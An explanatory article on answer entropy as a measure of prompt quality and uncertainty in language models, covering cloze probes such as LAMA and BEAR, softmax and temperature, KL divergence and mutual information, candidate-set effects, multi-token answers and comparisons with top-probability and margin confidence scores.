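# Answer entropy in language models as a measure of prompt quality and uncertainty

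## Fill-in-the-blank prompts, answer distributions and entropy

Answer entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the possible answers to a question. It is low when one answer takes nearly all the probability and high when many answers share it. Researchers use it to judge how sure a model is of an answer and to compare prompts, on the view that a prompt is more informative if it leaves fewer likely answers. Unlike accuracy, entropy can be calculated from the model's output alone, without a list of correct answers. In *Dissecting Paraphrases*, for instance, Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) averaged entropy over many prompts to see whether a model is less uncertain when given wordings like "Paris is a city and is the capital of [MASK]" or "The city Paris is the capital of [MASK]".

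### From a blank to a probability

Masked language models are trained to fill in blanks like the ones in those sentences. Developers hide random words in ordinary text and adjust the model until it predicts them well from the text on both sides. The best-known example is BERT, introduced in *BERT* (2018) and trained on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. This kind of training goes back to the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise that Taylor described in 1953. After training, anyone can write a new sentence with a blank in it, called a cloze prompt, and see what the model puts there.

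BERT chooses from a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("scrolling" enters as "scroll" and "ing"). For each prompt the network computes a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence, at the position of the blank. A learned matrix then converts the vector into one score z for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

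p(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(y′))

where the sum runs over all the candidates y′. Suppose that only four candidates are in the running for "Paris is the capital of [MASK]", and that their scores are 1.39 for France, 0.69 for Texas and 0 each for Europe and Kentucky. (Texas and Kentucky both have a town named Paris.) The exponentials are 4, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Only the differences between scores matter: adding ten to all four would change nothing, and a lead of 0.69 always means twice the probability.

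The result is the answer distribution, which gives each candidate a probability, and these probabilities sum to one. Experimenters choose the candidates. *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of the field by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), describes experiments that allow only words of the right type, such as names of countries.

### The LAMA probe and the trouble with wording

Cloze prompts became a way to test factual knowledge when *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the LAMA probe. Most of its facts are triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For most relations, the researchers wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. The largest part of the probe covers 41 Wikidata relations, with about 34,000 facts. Objects had to be single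 tokens, and every model ranked the same set of about 21,000 candidates, because a model with a larger vocabulary would otherwise have had more ways to go wrong.

Petroni and colleagues scored the models mainly by P@1, the share of facts for which the correct object ranks first. Where a relation allows several correct objects, they removed the other correct ones from the ranking before scoring each one. On the Wikidata facts, the smaller BERT model reached 31.1% and the larger one 32.3%. A baseline that always gives the most frequent object for each relation gets 22.0%, so a system can earn a good part of the score while ignoring the subject. Scores also varied widely by type of relation. The larger BERT scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", and 24.3% on many-to-many relations.

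P@1 discards most of the answer distribution, as two examples from Petroni and colleagues show, with log probabilities converted to percentages. For "Adolphe Adam died in [MASK]", the larger BERT gave Paris about 61% and London, the next most likely answer, about 3%. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it gave Rome and Florence about 17% each, Naples 15%, Milan 9% and Bologna 8%. Conti was born in Florence, but Rome ranked first, so P@1 counts this as a miss like any other, even though the model gave Florence almost the same probability as Rome. The spread does seem to carry information, though, because across the Wikidata facts a higher log probability for the first answer correlated strongly with a higher P@1.

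Petroni and colleagues described their figures as a lower bound on what the models know, because they knew that another template would sometimes have given a better result. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise that bound. They reasoned that a model may have been trained on a fact in quite different words from those of the prompt. Training text might contain "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii", while the experimenter asks where Obama "was born". They collected alternative prompts by mining Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and by translating existing prompts into German and back.

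Using the best single prompt for each relation raised the smaller BERT's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of several prompts (an ensemble) raised it to 39.6%. Some of the gains came from tiny changes in wording. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a template about sports players' positions added 23.2 percentage points for that relation. The model itself stayed the same across prompts, so a wrong answer to one wording is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

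*AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) soon raised the bound again, to 43.3%, by using a computer search to choose the words of a single template for each relation. The templates were often not English. The one for sports positions put the words "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive" between the player's name and the blank.

A prompt can also raise accuracy without improving recall. Shin and colleagues warn that where one answer dominates the training data, their prompts often just make that answer more likely. Jiang and colleagues had noticed the same problem (more than half of the correct answers for native language were French), and also computed an average in which each distinct correct answer counts equally. On that stricter measure, the smaller BERT improved from 22.8% to 26.6% at best, a gain of less than four points, compared with more than eight on the ordinary score.

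These figures are now dated. The larger BERT has only 340 million parameters, and most language models today work from left to right, predicting each word from the words before it, so they cannot use the text after a blank. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) points out that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate such models, and later datasets use questions instead. The difficulty about wording remains. Jiang and colleagues and Shin and colleagues both chose their prompts using facts whose answers they already had, so their methods don't help someone who wants to compare prompts without known answers.

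### Entropy and the effective number of answers

Entropy in this sense comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. It starts from the surprise of a single outcome, which Shannon set at −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p. Dive into Deep Learning's *Information Theory*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with playing cards. Learning that a card is a heart gives 2 bits, since there are four equally likely suits, and learning that it is the three of spades gives about 5.7 bits, since there are 52 cards. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

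H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

For the four answers to "Paris is the capital of [MASK]" the sum goes as follows.

| Answer | Probability | Surprise in bits | Probability × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Texas | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Europe | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Kentucky | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.75 |

The answer entropy is 1.75 bits. Entropy ranges from 0, when one answer has all the probability, to log₂ k bits, when all k candidates are equally likely. The maximum is 2 bits for four candidates and a little over 14 for LAMA's 21,000. Some researchers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits (McAllester, 2023, *Some Information Theory*), so 1.75 bits is about 1.21 nats.

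Entropy is often easier to picture when converted from bits into an effective number of answers, which is two to the power of the entropy. Here that is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, so the distribution is as uncertain as a choice among 3.4 equally likely answers. Linzbach and colleagues read their results this way when they write that an entropy of 3 means the model has narrowed the decision to 8 words. Their reading is fair as long as the 8 words aren't taken literally. Eight answers at 12.5% each have an entropy of 3 bits, but so does a distribution with one answer at 50% and sixteen others at about 3% each, where most people would see a clear favourite.

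A more serious limit is that entropy does not measure whether the model's answers are correct. If France and Texas trade places, so that Texas has 0.5 and France 0.25, the model's first answer changes from right to wrong. The entropy is still 1.75 bits, because the sum contains the same four terms in a different order. This follows from one of the conditions that Dive into Deep Learning lists as leading to Shannon's formula, which is that the amount of information must not depend on what the outcomes are called.

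Real prompts can also produce concentrated answers when the top answer is wrong. Jiang and colleagues list BERT's five most probable answers to three prompts about DirectX, a piece of Microsoft software. For "DirectX is developed by [MASK]", BERT gave Intel about 35% and Microsoft 11%. Microsoft came first for the other two prompts, with 11% against Intel's 10% for "DirectX is created by [MASK]" and 17% for "[MASK] released the DirectX". The top five answers together held about 58% of the probability under the first prompt, where BERT's top answer was wrong, compared with 32% under the second and 41% under the third.

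### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Cross-entropy does notice which answer is favoured. It is the average surprise when outcomes follow one distribution P and the probabilities come from another, Q:

CE(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) log₂ Q(y)

If France is the only right answer, P gives it probability 1 and the formula reduces to −log₂ Q(France). That is 1 bit for the original distribution and 2 bits after the swap with Texas. Training a masked language model means lowering this number, with the hidden word as the right answer. Calculating it requires P, which the original text supplies during training. Someone with a new question and no answer key doesn't have P, so they can't calculate it.

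KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the part of the cross-entropy that comes from the mismatch between the two distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y) / Q(y)) = CE(P, Q) − H(P)

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if P and Q switch roles. It is 0.25 bits between the original France–Texas distribution and the swapped one, although their entropies are equal. KL divergence can therefore show that changing the prompt has shifted probability between answers, even when the entropy is unchanged.

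Mutual information concerns a whole set of prompts. Take one template, insert many inputs, and compute the answer entropy for each; the mean is the average entropy. Then average the answer distributions themselves and compute the entropy of the result, the marginal entropy. With X for the input and Y for the answer,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = marginal entropy − average entropy

Suppose a template about capitals has two inputs, Paris and Rome. A model that answers France to the first and Italy to the second, each with certainty, has an average entropy of 0 and a marginal entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. For a model that answers France to both, also with certainty, all three values are 0, because the answer does not depend on the input. Average entropy alone does not distinguish these two models, which is one reason some researchers choose templates by mutual information.

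### Answer entropy and the perplexity of the prompt

Perplexity is a measure of how unexpected a given text is to a model. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

or, in words, the inverse of the typical probability that the model gave to each token as it came. The definition suits left-to-right models. BERT, as Jiang and colleagues remark, does not directly define a probability for a whole text.

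The perplexity of a prompt is easy to confuse with the effective number of answers, because both formulas turn an average surprise back into a count. Perplexity concerns the words that the experimenter wrote, while answer entropy concerns the missing word. "My neighbour's favourite city is [MASK]" is ordinary English and should have a low perplexity, yet it has hundreds of reasonable answers. The prompts of Shin and colleagues are close to gibberish, but they got more correct answers from BERT than any hand-written sentence had.

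In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) found that prompts with lower perplexity work better over a wide range of tasks. They limit the finding to reasonable prompts that are related to the task, so gibberish prompts do not refute it. Linzbach and colleagues cite this work to justify treating answer entropy as a sign of a prompt's quality, on the general principle that information-theoretic measures describe how good a prompt is. The support is weaker than it looks, because Gonen and colleagues measured how familiar the prompt's language was, while Linzbach and colleagues measured how spread out the answers were.

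The perplexity result has also not held up in every study. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested Llama-family models and several others with eleven prompts for each case, and found no definitive correlation between a prompt's perplexity and the model's performance.

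## How average entropy over candidate answers is computed

Computing an average entropy requires a model, a template, inputs to fill it and a set of candidate answers. Each of the six steps in the calculation involves a choice that can change the result, so a paper should report each choice.

1. Fill the template. Put each input (usually the subject of a fact) into the template and leave the answer blank. The paper should give the exact wording and explain how its authors picked the facts.
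2. Read the scores at the blank. Run the model on each prompt and take its score for every token in the vocabulary. The paper should name the exact version of the model, because even the cased and uncased versions of BERT split words differently.
3. Restrict to the candidates. Keep the scores of the candidate answers and drop the rest. The paper should describe the candidate set, its size and its treatment of variants such as "fight" and "Fight".
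4. Renormalise. Apply softmax to the remaining scores, so that the candidates' probabilities sum to one. Dividing each candidate's original probability by the total for all candidates gives the same result. The paper should state that total, and any change to the softmax temperature.
5. Compute the answer entropy of each prompt. The paper should state the base of the logarithm.
6. Average over the facts. The paper should say whether every fact or every relation counts equally, and how much the entropies vary.

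In symbols, for N prompts x₁ to x_N,

average entropy = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σ_y p(y | xᵢ) log₂ p(y | xᵢ)

where y runs over the candidates and p is the renormalised probability.

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) follow these steps in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*. They use left-to-right models, so the blank is the next word after the prompt. One example is a multiple-choice question about what an animal in a predicament might choose other than flight, whose five choices begin with leave, hunt, smell, feel and fight. The model assigned 28% to "fight" and 6% to "Fight", which the researchers added together because both begin the same answer. They dropped "flee", which had about 1%, because none of the choices begins with it. After renormalising, fight had 60%, feel 19%, hunt 11%, leave 8% and smell 2%, which gives an answer entropy of 1.65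 bits, or about 3.1 effective answers. The method only works if every choice begins with a different token, so they removed questions whose choices shared a first word, like "the dog" and "the cat".

### What the candidate set does

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 30,000 words. No other word has even a thousandth of a percent, so there is one clear favourite. Over the whole vocabulary, though, the entropy is

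0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(30,000/0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 1.82 = 1.96 bits

which is as much as an even choice among nearly four answers. If the researcher keeps only 100 candidates (the favourite and 99 of the others) and renormalises, the favourite rises to 0.9996 and the entropy falls to about 0.007 bits. The model and the prompt are the same in both calculations.

The difference has an exact breakdown. Let m be the share of probability that the candidates held before renormalising, and h(m) the entropy of the two-way split between candidates and all other words. Then

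H(all words) = h(m) + m × H(candidates) + (1 − m) × H(other words)

In the example, m is about 0.90, and the three terms are 0.47, 0.006 and 1.48 bits. The last term, three quarters of the original entropy, comes from the spread among words that the restriction removes. m is therefore worth reporting. If it is close to 1, the choice of candidates hardly matters, and if it is small, the entropy over the candidates describes a minor part of the model's prediction.

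Restricting the candidates can also raise the entropy. In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) noticed that for "[X] was born in [MASK]" English BERT predicts cities, while multilingual BERT predicts years. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to one year and spreads the rest evenly over 100 cities. The entropy over all 101 answers is 1.13 bits, but over the cities alone it is 6.64 bits, the maximum for 100 candidates.

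Kassner and colleagues wanted to test knowledge of cities, so they ranked only answers of the right type, using all the objects in the dataset for each relation as candidates. They argue that without this restriction, results also depend on whether the model has recognized the answer type and whether the answer fits the grammar. In French, for example, "in" is "à" before Chypre, "au" before Mexique and "en" before Inde, so any single template is wrong for some countries. For multi-token answers, the restriction raised average accuracy across 53 languages from 3% to 17%.

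Restricting candidates to the right type has a drawback for entropy when the experiment tests supplementary information. A list of countries already supplies much of the information that the clause "which is a country" would add to the prompt. When entropy is computed over the whole vocabulary, adding that clause may lower it just by moving probability from other words to countries, even if the model is no closer to choosing between France and Italy. This part of the decrease disappears when entropy is computed over a list of countries. An experimenter who computes both entropies can separate the shift toward countries from any narrowing among them. Linzbach and colleagues test clauses of this kind but do not specify the candidate set behind their entropies, so a reader cannot tell how much each effect contributes to any change.

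Candidate lists of the right type also vary in length between relations. *BEAR*, a newer probe of factual knowledge (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), uses 5 to 60 candidates per relation, so the maximum entropy ranges from 2.3 to 5.9 bits.

### Models with different vocabularies

Petroni and colleagues compared BERT, which has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, with ELMo, an older model with about 800,000. A uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary has an entropy of 14.9 bits for BERT and 19.6 for ELMo. A larger vocabulary can also raise the entropy of confident answers. If both models give one token a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the others, the entropy is 1.96 bits for BERT and 2.43 for ELMo.

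Dividing the entropy by log₂ k, its maximum for k candidates, puts every result between 0 and 1 and shows how far an answer distribution is from pure guessing. An entropy of 2 bits, for example, is close to the maximum for a list of 5 countries and far from it for a list of 60. But the division does not make results from different vocabularies comparable. A model that splits its probability evenly between France and Italy has an entropy of 1 bit whatever the size of its vocabulary. After the division, the figure is 0.067 for 30,000 tokens and 0.051 for 800,000. In the example with 0.9 on one word, the division even reverses the order, giving 0.132 for the smaller vocabulary and 0.124 for the larger.

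Differences in how models split words also complicate the calculation. The cased BERT splits "Togo" into "To" and "go", while the uncased BERT has it as one token. Of 194 country names, Wiland and colleagues found that the cased BERT splits 32%, the uncased BERT 27% and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, 88%. RoBERTa can therefore fill a single blank with very few complete country names. If it assigns probability to the first piece of a name, several countries may share that piece, which would make the entropy at the blank lower than the entropy over countries.

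LAMA's shared candidate set, which holds only tokens found in every model's vocabulary, avoids some of this and is fairer than separate vocabularies, but it shrinks with each model added. Wiland and colleagues found that limiting the test to RoBERTa's single tokens removes 63% of LAMA's Wikidata facts on average across relations, and every fact about which instrument a musician plays. Petroni and colleagues needed only the ranking of the shared tokens, which renormalising does not change. But entropy depends on the probabilities themselves, and models may assign different shares of their probability to tokens outside the shared set. Two models can therefore have the same entropy over the shared tokens even if one assigned most of its probability elsewhere.

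### Units and temperature

Much software uses natural logarithms by default, so an entropy may be in nats even if nobody chose that unit. For an entropy in nats, the effective number of answers is e raised to the entropy. In the France and Texas example, using 2 as the base instead of e gives 2.3 rather than the correct 3.4.

Linzbach and colleagues use "binary entropy" to mean entropy in bits, since they equate an entropy of 3 with 8 words. In information theory, the term usually means the entropy of a choice between two outcomes, like h(m) above, which never exceeds 1 bit.

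Softmax can also include a temperature T, which divides every score before the exponential:

p(y) = exp(z(y)/T) / Σ exp(z(y′)/T)

The usual temperature is 1. For the four scores in the France and Texas example, a temperature of 2 raises the entropy from 1.75 to 1.94 bits, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 1.19 bits. France stays first and Texas second at all three temperatures, so P@1 does not change. Two papers that use different temperatures can therefore report quite different entropies even when all their answers match. Some researchers fit the temperature to data with known answers so that the model's probabilities match how often it is right.

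### Averaging over facts

If two prompts have entropies of 0 and 6 bits, their average entropy is 3 bits, which corresponds to 8 effective answers. However, one prompt has 1 effective answer and the other has 64, so 8 describes neither of them. The mean of the effective numbers is (1 + 64)/2 = 32.5. Both calculations are correct, but raising two to the power of the average entropy gives the geometric mean of the effective numbers (here √(1 × 64) = 8), which is never larger than the arithmetic mean. A claim that a template "narrows the choice to 8 words" should therefore include a measure of the spread across prompts, such as the quartiles or a histogram.

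The average entropy also depends on how facts are weighted. Petroni and colleagues average P@1 within each relation and then across relations, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with a thousand. Averaging entropy this way can give a very different result from averaging over all facts directly. If one relation has 1,000 facts at 1 bit each and another has 100 facts at 6 bits each, the average is 1.45 bits over facts and 3.5 bits over relations.

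The average also depends on which facts are included. Linzbach and colleagues compute entropy only for facts where the model ranks the correct answer in its top ten for the simplest prompt, reasoning that the model knows these facts. This selection requires an answer key, which the entropy calculation otherwise doesn't need. It also gives each model its own set of facts, so one model's lower average could come from the facts rather than the model. Comparing two templates on the same model and the same facts is safer, particularly if the researcher computes the difference for each fact before averaging.

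Sampling error is a smaller worry. If the entropies have a standard deviation of 2 bits, an average over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.09 bits.

### Answers of several tokens

So far each answer has been one token. Petroni and colleagues used only single-token answers because predicting longer ones needs extra settings, which they thought would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. But Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) report in *X-FACTR*, a test in 23 languages, that more than 75% of Wikidata facts involve names of several tokens.

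The simplest extension is to write several masks in a row and multiply the probabilities at each. But this treats the hidden tokens as independent of each other given the visible text, as Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) point out in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*. Suppose a two-token blank can only be New York or Los Angeles, and both are equally likely. The first mask gets 50% New and 50% Los, and the second gets 50% York and 50% Angeles. Multiplying gives 25% each to New York, Los Angeles, New Angeles and Los York, so the entropy is 2 bits when it should be 1. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a model that fills three masks at once and produces "Barack Obama is a United of president by profession".

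Restricting the candidates to a list of real city names would rule out New Angeles, but this only works if all the names have the same number of tokens. BERT gives a distribution over single tokens with one mask and over pairs with two, but its output doesn't determine how to divide the total probability between the two lengths. Jiang and colleagues try every number of masks up to 5 for English and up to 10 for most other languages, then keep the answer with the highest confidence. A plain sum of log probabilities tends to favour short answers, because each extra token lowers it, so they also try dividing by the number of masks. Kassner and colleagues also use the average log probability per token. These scores can rank answers, but turning them into an entropy requires a further softmax across lengths, and the result depends on how the researcher corrected for length.

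Left-to-right models don't have this difficulty, because the probability of a longer answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If the answer is open-ended and no list of candidates exists, researchers sample whole answers instead.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

A masked model could also fill a two-token blank one token at a time, starting with either token and conditioning the other on it. The order makes no difference if the model's predictions fit a single joint distribution over pairs, but masked models' predictions are not guaranteed to do so. *CONTESTS* (2024), a paper on testing this kind of consistency, has a small example with two words that can each be y or n. Suppose a model gives the second word a 0.9 probability of being y, and the first word a 0.9 probability of being y if the second is. Then the pair (y, y) has a probability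 of 0.81. If the same model gives the first word a 0.1 probability of being y, and the second word a 0.1 probability of being y if the first is, the same pair has a probability of 0.01. The entropy over pairs can also differ between the two orders.

*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) uses a counting argument to explain why a masked model's predictions can contradict each other. With a vocabulary of V words, a distribution over texts of L words has V^L − 1 free numbers. A left-to-right model specifies exactly that many, so its predictions can't contradict each other in this way. A masked model that predicts one hidden word from all the others specifies L × (V^L − V^(L−1)). For two-word texts and a vocabulary of two, that is 4 numbers, while a coherent distribution has only 3 free numbers. Training might still make the 4 numbers consistent, but nothing guarantees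 it.

To test whether a model's conditional probabilities are consistent with each other, Young and colleagues took pairs of neighbouring words from web text, such as "Brown cats", and generated alternatives, such as "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs". Eight conditional probabilities link four such pairs, and in a coherent distribution any seven of them determine the eighth. Over 7,431 sets of four, RoBERTa's value and the value implied by the other seven differed by about 0.8 in natural log probability, so one was typically more than twice the other. Sometimes the implied probability was greater than 1. The researchers admit that they built the sets in a somewhat unprincipled way and that other sets might give different figures, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from the sampling alone. The newer and much larger UL2-20B is also inconsistent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam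 in many subjects, it gave different answers 14% of the time on average when the same question was masked in two different ways.

Torroba Hennigen and Kim tried to fix the problem by computing the coherent distribution over two words that is closest to BERT's own conditional probabilities. On adjacent words in one dataset, the typical probability of each true word rose from about 1 in 75, when they treated the words as independent, to 1 in 22. But each pair took more than 28,000 runs of the model, and the method is impossible for whole sentences.

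The entropy at a single blank is still well defined, because softmax always produces one proper distribution there. This is a good reason for the field's preference for single-token answers.

### How newer probes score long answers

BEAR, the probe by Wiland and colleagues, writes each candidate into the template instead of leaving a blank, as in "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and ranks the candidates by the log-likelihood the model gives the whole sentence. For left-to-right models, this is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. For masked models, the substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes as the sum of each token's log probability when only that token is masked.

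The substitute scores words made of several pieces too highly, because each piece is easy to guess from the others. For example, if "souvenir" is split into "so", "uven" and "ir", any one of them is easy to guess from the other two. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, fix this by also masking the pieces to the right of the target piece within the same word. BEAR uses their version.

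Wiland and colleagues also tested scoring only the answer's tokens, which for a single-token answer means using the score at the mask. This was significantly less accurate than scoring whole sentences, so the probabilities used to compute answer entropy are not the best ones for identifying correct answers.

BEAR uses only the ranking of the candidate answers, but applying another softmax to their log-likelihoods gives probabilities from which entropy can be computed. In the Uganda example, the log-likelihoods are −6.2 for Kampala, −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 65%, 26%, 7% and 2%, with an entropy of 1.29 bits. If the model is left-to-right, these are its true probabilities for the four sentences, given that one of them occurs. BERT's values can't be interpreted this way, because a pseudo-log-likelihood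 is not the logarithm of any probability of the sentence.

Wiland and colleagues found that adding up the token scores usually ranks candidates better than taking their mean, because the mean favours long words whose last pieces are nearly certain. Taking the mean distorts entropy more than it distorts the ranking. If the four sentences about Uganda had eight tokens each, taking the mean would act like a temperature of 8, which would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the entropy to 1.98 bits out of a possible 2.

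Adding up the scores has its own bias. Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Cosine Similarity as Logits?*, ran BEAR's method with a left-to-right model on 500 questions about how words relate in meaning. Correct answers with more tokens ranked worse (correlation 0.48 in the paper's text and 0.61 in its plot). They read this as a bias against long names, assuming that questions with long answers are no harder than others. That may not be quite true, since long names are often rare.

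The other objection is computing time, because the model has to process every candidate for every question. For a dataset with 93,003 questions and about 41,000 candidates, Jinno and colleagues estimated that BEAR would need 330 days on one graphics card, even with a very small model. Their alternative took 16 minutes. It represents each question and each candidate as a vector and ranks candidates by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. But cosines only range from −1 to 1, so softmax at a temperature of 1 would make the best candidate at most 7.4 times as probable as the worst. Any entropy computed this way would depend almost entirely on the temperature the researcher picked.

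### Highest probability and margin

Entropy is one of several ways to reduce an answer distribution to a single number. Two simpler ones are the probability of the top answer and the margin, which is the log probability of the top answer minus that of the runner-up. A distribution that is more certain than another by entropy can be less certain by either of these measures.

| Answer distribution | Highest probability | Margin (natural log) | Entropy in bits |
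|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers at 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| One at 50%, sixteen at about 3% | 0.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| One at 90%, one at 10% | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.47 |
| One at 90%, 30,000 sharing 10% | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.96 |

An even tie between two answers is more certain by entropy than a clear favourite with sixteen weak rivals, but less certain by margin. Entropy is better for judging how many answers are still possible, while margin and top probability are more useful to someone who will act on the top answer. An entropy of H bits means the top answer has a probability of at least 2^(−H), so low entropy guarantees a high top probability. However, a high top probability does not guarantee low entropy when the vocabulary is large, as the last row shows.

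The margin is also the least sensitive to the choices in this section. Renormalising over a smaller candidate set leaves it unchanged as long as the top two answers stay in the set. Changing the temperature multiplies every margin by the same factor, so the prompts stay in the same order. Both choices can change the entropy of each prompt and the order of prompts ranked by entropy.

Yoshikawa and Okazaki (2023), in *Selective-LAMA*, tested how well such scores separate right answers from wrong ones in cloze prompts. A model answers only if its confidence score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more answers, but usually a larger share of them are wrong. Yoshikawa and Okazaki plot that share against the proportion of prompts answered and measure the area under the curve, so a smaller area is better. The table gives the results over all of LAMA, along with the best possible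 result, which would come from a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

| Confidence score | BERT (smaller) | BERT (larger) | RoBERTa (smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.545 | 0.506 | 0.599 |
| Margin | 0.548 | 0.525 | 0.610 |
| Best possible | 0.413 | 0.388 | 0.474 |

The highest probability did slightly better than the margin for all three models, though on the Wikidata facts alone the margin did better for the smaller BERT (0.470 against 0.478). Five other scores brought little or no improvement, and the one based on how natural the completed sentence is did clearly worse. Yoshikawa and Okazaki conclude that the highest probability is a strong baseline but not always the best choice. Entropy was not among their seven scores, so the experiment does not show whether it would beat the simpler measures.

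Their results also vary a good deal between templates. The smaller BERT was right for 62% of prompts of the form "The capital of [X] is [MASK]" and 65% of the form "[X] used to communicate in [MASK]". For capitals, its ten most confident answers were all correct. For languages, four of the top ten were wrong, including Arabic for Muhammad Ali, and five languages made up 78% of all its answers. The area under the curve was 0.121 for capitals and 0.278 for languages, so confidence predicted correctness much better for capitals, although accuracy was nearly the same.

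## When a fall in entropy means that information was gained

In Shannon's theory, a fall in entropy equals the information gained only on average over everything one might observe, and only when the probabilities are consistent with one another. This holds whether or not those probabilities are correct. Researchers who judge prompts by entropy make a broader claim, that any prompt that lowers a model's entropy must have given the model information, because entropy measures uncertainty and information is whatever reduces it. By this reasoning, if the answer entropy is 3 bits under one wording and 1 bit under another, the second wording has supplied 2 bits more.

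### One observation can raise entropy

Suppose an archive has 100 travel stories about towns named Paris, 90 of them about the one in France and 10 about the one in Texas. A reader who picks a story at random should give France a probability of 0.9 and Texas 0.1, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. All ten stories about the Texas town mention cowboys, as do ten of those about the French one. If the reader's story mentions cowboys, the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5, and the entropy rises by 0.53 bits. If it doesn't, the story must be about France, and the entropy falls to 0.

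| The story | Share of stories | New probabilities (France, Texas) | Fall in entropy | KL divergence of new from old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions cowboys | 20% | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.53 | 0.74 |
| Doesn't mention them | 80% | 1, 0 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Average | | | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Over all the stories, entropy falls by 0.27 bits on average, which is the mutual information between the clue and the place. This average fall can never be negative, but a single observation can raise entropy, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a survey of methods for choosing experiments, points out. The readers whose entropy rose still learned something, because they were nearly sure of France and now have good reason to doubt it.

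When the old distribution is uniform, the fall in entropy equals the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old, because the KL divergence of any distribution from a uniform one over k answers is log₂ k minus the distribution's entropy. For example, if someone starts with even odds on France, Texas, Europe and Kentucky and moves to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, entropy falls by 0.25 bits, from 2 to 1.75, and the KL divergence is also 0.25 bits. From any other starting point, the two numbers can differ. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), a paper on inductive reasoning, states that every act of learning lowers entropy by an amount equal to this KL divergence, but the cowboy stories are a counterexample.

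Even the guarantee about averages holds only if the old distribution equals the weighted average of the new ones. The reader in the archive meets this condition, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. A masked language model may not, because it computes one distribution for a short prompt and another for a longer prompt, and nothing forces the two to be consistent, just as nothing forced consistency on the predictions that Young and colleagues tested. Experimenters also choose which detail to add to a prompt, instead of drawing it at random from the details that might have been there. So a true and relevant addition can raise a model's entropy, even on average over many facts, without contradicting Shannon.

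### Entropy difference or KL divergence

The two measures of information in the table rank the clues in opposite orders. The fall in entropy is larger for a story without cowboys, and the KL divergence is larger for a story with them. Averaged over all possible observations, however, the two measures are equal. This follows from KL(new‖old) = CE(new, old) − H(new). The new distributions average to the old one, so the first term averages to H(old). The average KL divergence is therefore H(old) minus the average of H(new), which is the average fall in entropy.

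The fall in entropy and the KL divergence differ most clearly when beliefs reverse. If the probability of France drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and that of Texas rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the entropy stays at 0.47 bits, but the KL divergence is 0.8 × log₂ 9, or 2.54 bits.

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), Lindley applied Shannon's ideas to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015), an overview, explains that Lindley treated the negative of entropy as an amount of information, so the information from an experiment is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. The overview compares this with KL divergence, by which an observation always brings a gain of information, though it may also increase uncertainty. The two measures give the same value when averaged over the possible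 results. Lindley's measure uses this average, which is needed to compare experiments before running them.

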